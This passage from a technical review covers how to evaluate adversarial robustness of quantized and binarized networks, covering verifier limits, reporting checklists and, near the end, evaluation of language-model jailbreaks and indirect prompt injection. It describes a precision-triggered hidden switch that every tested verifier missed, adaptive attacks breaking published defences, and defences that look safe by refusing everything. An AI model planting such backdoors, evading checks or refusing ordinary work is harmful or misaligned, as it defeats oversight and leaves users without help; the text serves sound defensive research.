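Giacobbe and colleagues also ran an iterated gradient attack designed for quantized networks. At 6 bits, the attack missed three of the nine images that were classified correctly but vulnerable. It missed four of 13 at 7 bits and none of ten at 10 bits. The samples are small, but gradient attacks seem to become more reliable as precision rises.

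Size was the main obstacle. For a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the solver proved robustness for 99% of the tested images at 6 bits but did not finish on any at 7 bits or above. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* later reported speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over existing tools, so the running times in the table are no longer the best available.

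### When the proof and the program differ

Most verifiers for full-precision networks use real arithmetic in their proofs, but computers run the networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ equals 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, while in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which a graphics processor may change between runs.

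Szász and colleagues used this sum to build a hidden switch into a digit classifier. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, and every one missed a switch triggered by a precision other than the one the verifier used. All eight also missed a switch that depended on the order of additions, although that switch never activated in the environments tested.

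These networks were sabotaged, and an ordinary network should rarely change its answers so drastically. Still, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to an ordinary pretrained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because the order of additions doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the available bits. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to proofs that hold in practice. The verifier still has to use the device's rounding rule and word length. For example, Giacobbe and colleagues assume enough bits to prevent overflow, so their proofs would not cover a chip where sums overflow.

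### Results from 2025 and 2026

Verifiers can also contain bugs, and tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly returned wrong answers. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) address this with a solver that writes out its proof and a separate, formally verified checker that tests each step. While building the system, they found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

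The benchmark has 960 robustness questions about binary networks, with the size of the perturbation limited by the number of input bits flipped. The networks were robust in 125 cases, and the system produced a checked proof for 124 of them within its time limits. The best earlier approach did so for 77.

Yang and colleagues also estimate how many adversarial examples exist. Their program adds random conditions that each exclude about half the remaining examples, until few enough are left to count. If five remain after 20 conditions, the estimate is $5 \times 2^{20}$, or about 5.2 million. They obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, each with at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. These estimates can distinguish a network with a handful of adversarial examples for an image from one with millions, although both have zero robust accuracy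 on that image.

Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tighten the integer program with inequalities that rule out many misleading fractional solutions. Their method verifies binary networks at larger perturbations than earlier integer programs could within the same time limit.

*ProCerDCL* (2026) works on 8-bit networks compiled with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running models on its graphics processors, but it offers a weaker guarantee. It samples random changes to an image and certifies that errors are rare among them. On two such networks, it reached a conclusion for 100 and 99 of 100 inputs, while an attack succeeded on 55.3% and 65.3% of 300 inputs. These results are compatible because an attacker needs to find only one change that causes an error, and random sampling will almost certainly miss such changes if they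 are, say, ten out of a billion allowed. These certificates therefore don't give a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### What the proofs leave out

Exact proofs at a perturbation bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 exist for sparse binary networks with about 35% clean accuracy. The multi-bit proofs by Giacobbe and colleagues cover small digit classifiers at bounds of 1/255 or 2/255. Attacks on digit classifiers commonly use a much larger bound of 0.3, or about 76/255. Yang and colleagues list large binary vision and language models, and quantized networks on devices, as future work.

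A developer may also reasonably prefer a network without a robustness proof. Mądry's full-precision CIFAR-10 network kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost twice the exact 22.55% of the best binary network in the table. Its true robust accuracy may be lower, but it would have to be below 22.55% for the binary network to be more robust.

A proof also covers only the threat model it was written for. A proof for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value doesn't apply to a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. It also doesn't cover an attacker who alters the stored weights, a threat that *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) treats separately. Each proof concerns one image, so certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often the network will be robust on new images.

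## What a fair report should contain

Few networks in use have a proof of robustness, so readers usually have to judge a robustness claim from attack results. They can do this only if the report describes the network, the assumed attacker and the attacks in enough detail for someone else to find any mistakes.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues included a checklist for such reports in their 2019 guide. Following any item on it would have exposed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of.

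A fair report should start with a precise threat model, which must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the network. Random numbers newly drawn for each image meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The secret pairing of classes in the dummy-class defence would probably fail too.

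Designers should then test the complete defence with attacks adapted to it. Researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings on earlier defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work badly on a new one. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in adversarial training, because the network may have learned to resist only that attack.

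The report should include clean accuracy because a defence can do more harm than good. If attacks are rare and their consequences mild, even a small loss of accuracy on clean images may be unacceptable. If the defence can reject inputs, the report should also show how many clean images it rejects at each setting.

Designers should release their code and the exact trained network they tested. An eight-page conference paper can rarely specify a defence completely, and rebuilding one from its description is slow and risky. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them.

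An attack also needs enough steps to converge. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although an attack on one defence needed a million. The extra steps rarely make the threat model less realistic, since few attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Using at least ten random starting points per image is sensible.

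A fair report should include checks for attacks that fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. It should plot accuracy against the perturbation bound and extend the curve until accuracy collapses. At an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey, so no network can do better than random guessing. The report should also include a gradient-free attack, a label-only attack and a random search that tries a few hundred thousand changes to each of about a hundred images, which takes little compute. If random search finds an adversarial example that the other attacks missed, those attacks need more work.

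Running more attacks helps only if they differ. BIM and PGD are so similar that reporting both adds little to reporting one. Testers should combine the results of the attacks image by image. They should also compare the defence with the corrected figures for earlier work. If an earlier defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

Carlini and colleagues tell readers not to use the list as a scorecard. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all.

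### Why adaptive tests still fell short

By 2020, nearly all published defences came with an adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen they examined. They blame how designers used the available tools rather than the tools themselves. They link seven cases to the need to attack the whole defence, five to the need for a consistent loss, and five to the choice of search method and settings.

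One of these defences, Mixup Inference, blends each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the network's outputs. On an adversarially trained network, the designers' adaptive attack did about as well as attacks that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a warning, because knowledge of a defence should normally help the attacker. The appendix of the Mixup Inference paper described a reasonable attack that averages gradients at every step, but the code ran ordinary attacks to the end and averaged the finished adversarial examples. Averaging the results of a weak attack is unlikely to produce a strong one.

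They found another fault by reading the code of a defence that detects adversarial examples. The designers' version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Cross-entropy gradients can be 100,000 times smaller when a network is confident than when it is unsure, so without that step the attack hardly changed images the network was confident about. At a bound of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% with a loss based on score differences, although the two losses usually give similar results.

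A third defence, ME-Net, hides random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its designers used BPDA to get a gradient through the reconstruction, but computed the gradient at each step for only one random choice of pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 choices cut the accuracy of the ordinary network from 35% to 15% and that of the adversarially trained one from 50% to 32%.

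Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers contributed to the problem because most showed only the final, successful attack, and designers copied it without learning how to find others. They recommend that defence papers discuss adaptive attacks in the main text and move results from standard attacks to an appendix. A useful report would also list the attacks the designers tried and explain why they expected each one to work.

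### Further duties for quantized and structured models

The 2019 checklist advises designers who use a layer without a usable gradient to explain why they need it, approximate its gradient, and confirm that the attack works on an undefended network containing the same layer. The last check is easy for a quantized network. The tester quantizes a network without adversarial training and attacks it at 8/255. In Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments, such networks fell to almost zero accuracy once the attack worked. If the attack leaves 40% accuracy, it is too weak to test the network in the claim.

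Testers should attack the model using the exact arithmetic it uses in deployment. The report should state the bit width of the weights and activations, which layers stay at full precision, how values are rounded, and which software runs the network. Testers may search for adversarial examples on a differentiable stand-in, but they should count only errors on the deployed version. Before counting errors, they should also round the altered images to integer pixel values and check that the images are still within the perturbation bound. Otherwise the attack may rely on changes that an ordinary image file cannot store.

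**A report should state how the attack obtained its gradients.** "We ran PGD" could mean that the software returned zeros, a straight-through estimate, or the gradient of a full-precision copy of the model. These attacks can give very different results on the same network. The report should also give the share of images on which the gradient was zero.

**A fair report should include a gradient-free attack run to convergence.** An attack that compares outputs at nearby points can still get stuck if the points are too close together to cross a rounding threshold, so the report should give the distance between them. It should also plot accuracy against the number of queries, because if accuracy is still falling at the last query, the final value is a poor estimate of where it would level off. A label-only attack is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on small changes in the scores.

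**Testers should optimise the attack again for each precision.** *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a common shortcut in which testers make adversarial examples on the original network and try them on a transformed version. Whether the examples fool the transformed network depends heavily on how similar the two networks are, so resisting them doesn't establish robustness in general. Reusing attack settings tuned on the full-precision network causes a similar problem. Testers should put the same amount of tuning into each precision, even if the best settings differ.

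The quantized model and its full-precision twin should have the same clean accuracy, training data, activation function and adversarial training. If their clean accuracies still differ, the report can add robust accuracy on the images that both classify correctly. A second full-precision network, trained from a different random start, would show how much results vary between training runs at the same precision. Without it, readers can't tell whether a two-point gap comes from rounding or from chance in training.

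For a pruned or low-rank network, the report should give the number of remaining parameters, because the same nominal sparsity can mean very different sizes, and the accuracy of the original dense network. For a graph model, it should give the number of links the attacker may change and count only errors that remain after rounding every partial change to a whole link.

### An invented comparison

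Suppose a developer has a 4-bit image classifier and a full-precision version of it. Both had the same adversarial training, and both correctly classify 800 of 1,000 clean test images. The developer first runs a fixed set of three attacks at 8/255 on both networks, then runs an attack adapted to each one, with the same number of queries for tuning. The attack adapted to the 4-bit network uses straight-through gradients and larger steps. All the figures in this table are invented.

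| Test (invented figures) | 4-bit | Full-precision twin |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| PGD, loss based on score differences | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| Square Attack | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| Per-image worst case, three fixed attacks | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Adapted attack | 39.0% | 44.5% |
| Per-image worst case, all four attacks | 37.0% | 44.0% |

The 4-bit network does better under each of the three fixed attacks, and a report that gave only those results could show an average advantage of more than five points. But the attacks succeed against the 4-bit network on different images, so it is five points behind when each image is scored by its worst result across the three attacks.

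The reversal occurs because the three attacks overlap less on the 4-bit network. They succeed 250, 270 and 240 times there, a total of 760 successes over 400 images, so each vulnerable image falls to an average of 1.9 attacks. On the twin, 920 successes cover only 350 images, an average of 2.6. The attacks mostly succeed on the same images for the twin, whereas on the 4-bit network each fails on many images where another succeeds. A fourth attack is therefore likely to succeed on images that the first three missed, and the adapted attack adds 30 vulnerable images for the 4-bit network and ten for the twin.

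The final gap of seven points is too large to be a sampling accident, since the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points even if the two sets of results were independent. But 37.0% and 44.0% are both upper bounds, and a better attack might lower the twin's figure below 37%. The developer can say that the evidence no longer favours the 4-bit network. To show that the twin is more robust on these images, the developer would need to certify an accuracy above 37% for it.

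### Duties of those who publish attacks

People who attack a published defence should stay within its threat model or say clearly that they have left it. They should use the designers' released network and first reproduce the original figure. Tramèr and colleagues did this for ME-Net, getting results consistent with the designers' before they changed the attack. These steps rule out a badly rebuilt network as the cause of a large drop, which it could have been in the first attack on stochastic activation pruning.

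A report that introduces a new attack needs to test the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying it on networks already known to be weak, since it is easy to write an attack that never works.

A fair report should include the total computation each attack used, because two attacks with the same number of steps can do very different amounts of work. Some use one forward and one backward pass per step, while others add restarts or search for their own settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts every pass through the network and stops each attack at a common limit. It also keeps the best adversarial example found before the limit, so stopping the attack doesn't lose it.

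They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in more than 800 configurations and found five programming errors. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), scores attacks by how close they come to the smallest perturbations that any tested attack found. On CIFAR-10, APGD (the first attack in AutoAttack) scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A fair report therefore names the library and version as well as the attack, because the implementation can matter more than the choice of attack.

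Anyone who claims a new attack is better than older ones must tune the older ones equally well. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of more than 100 transfer attacks, suggests that some earlier studies did not compare attacks fairly. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) re-implemented more than 30 transfer attacks to compare them in one setting.

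But equal settings aren't always fair. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of commercial image-recognition services, used Carlini and Wagner's attack with its confidence setting at zero because the other attacks had no such setting. A higher value might have produced examples that transferred better. The study rightly limited its conclusions about each attack to the settings it used. A report that claims one attack is stronger than another should compare them at their best settings within the same budget.

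Attackers should also contact the designers before publishing. The designers know the defence best and are most likely to spot an error in the attack. If the target is a product in use, its owner also needs time to respond. The *Transfer Attacks Revisited* researchers informed the companies whose services they tested, and Amazon's cloud division and Baidu confirmed receiving the message.

### Cost, comparability and completeness

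Adaptive testing sometimes takes too much work. Tramèr and colleagues left out one adversarially trained version of ME-Net, which reconstructs pictures by a slower method, because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time and they could not obtain a trained copy. But much of the work in re-testing comes from missing code, which designers can prevent with little effort. Many of the successful attacks were also simpler than the ones they replaced. For a quantized network, a tester can start from published repairs such as straight-through gradients and logit scaling.

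Skipping the work may give a badly wrong figure, and not only for images. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well on a fixed test set.

Critics can also object that results from different adaptive attacks are hard to compare. If one network faces an attack that a specialist wrote over several weeks and another faces only AutoAttack, the first may rank lower just because it received more attention. Such uneven attention is common. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Reporting results from a standard suite alongside those from the adapted attack helps, because every network then faces the same minimum test. The per-image worst case then puts all the attacks on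 one scale. Neither step makes the effort equal, so the report should also say how long people spent on each network.

Critics are right that adaptive testing is never complete. Tramèr and colleagues state this as an informal theorem: for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They conclude that passing earlier attacks, including adaptive ones, is only a sanity check.

A tester has to stop attacking at some point and can explain why. Tramèr and colleagues did this after attacking the defence with one detector per class. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and their simple attack left less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They concluded that a much lower figure was unlikely. Readers can check this claim, though it is weaker than a proof.

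### When success is hard to define

All these standards require agreement on what counts as a successful attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images. An image classifier's label for a cat is either right or wrong, but harm has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful.

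Models used as judges can favour a defence unfairly. If the defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it may score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses. A defence can also look safe by refusing everything, so the tester has to measure usefulness too, and there is no single test set for that. Companies often update closed models without notice, so a later tester may be unable to repeat the experiment.

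The search for attacks is also harder, because people still find many of the strongest ones by hand. A report can't easily show that such a search has converged, since doubling a person's working time is a much less controlled experiment than doubling the number of PGD steps.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument. One is that greater difficulty is a sign of progress, because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but answer that most models still produce harmful output under some attack and that security depends on the worst case.

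They suggest that papers should say whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A single harmful answer can be enough to expose a vulnerability, even without a precise measure of harm. Advancing scientific understanding requires narrow, exactly defined problems, and comparing a language model with its quantized version is this kind of work. Researchers could, for example, limit the attacker to 20 added words, use programming tasks that the model passes or fails, and optimise the words separately for each precision. Open weights would let others repeat the test on the same models.

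A clear problem definition makes a report easier to check. If the designers of a quantized image classifier tested at 8/255 publish the bound, the arithmetic, the source of the gradients and the result for every image, another researcher can verify them. Even a clearly defined problem can be hard, and Rando and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small image changes is still unsolved after a decade of work.
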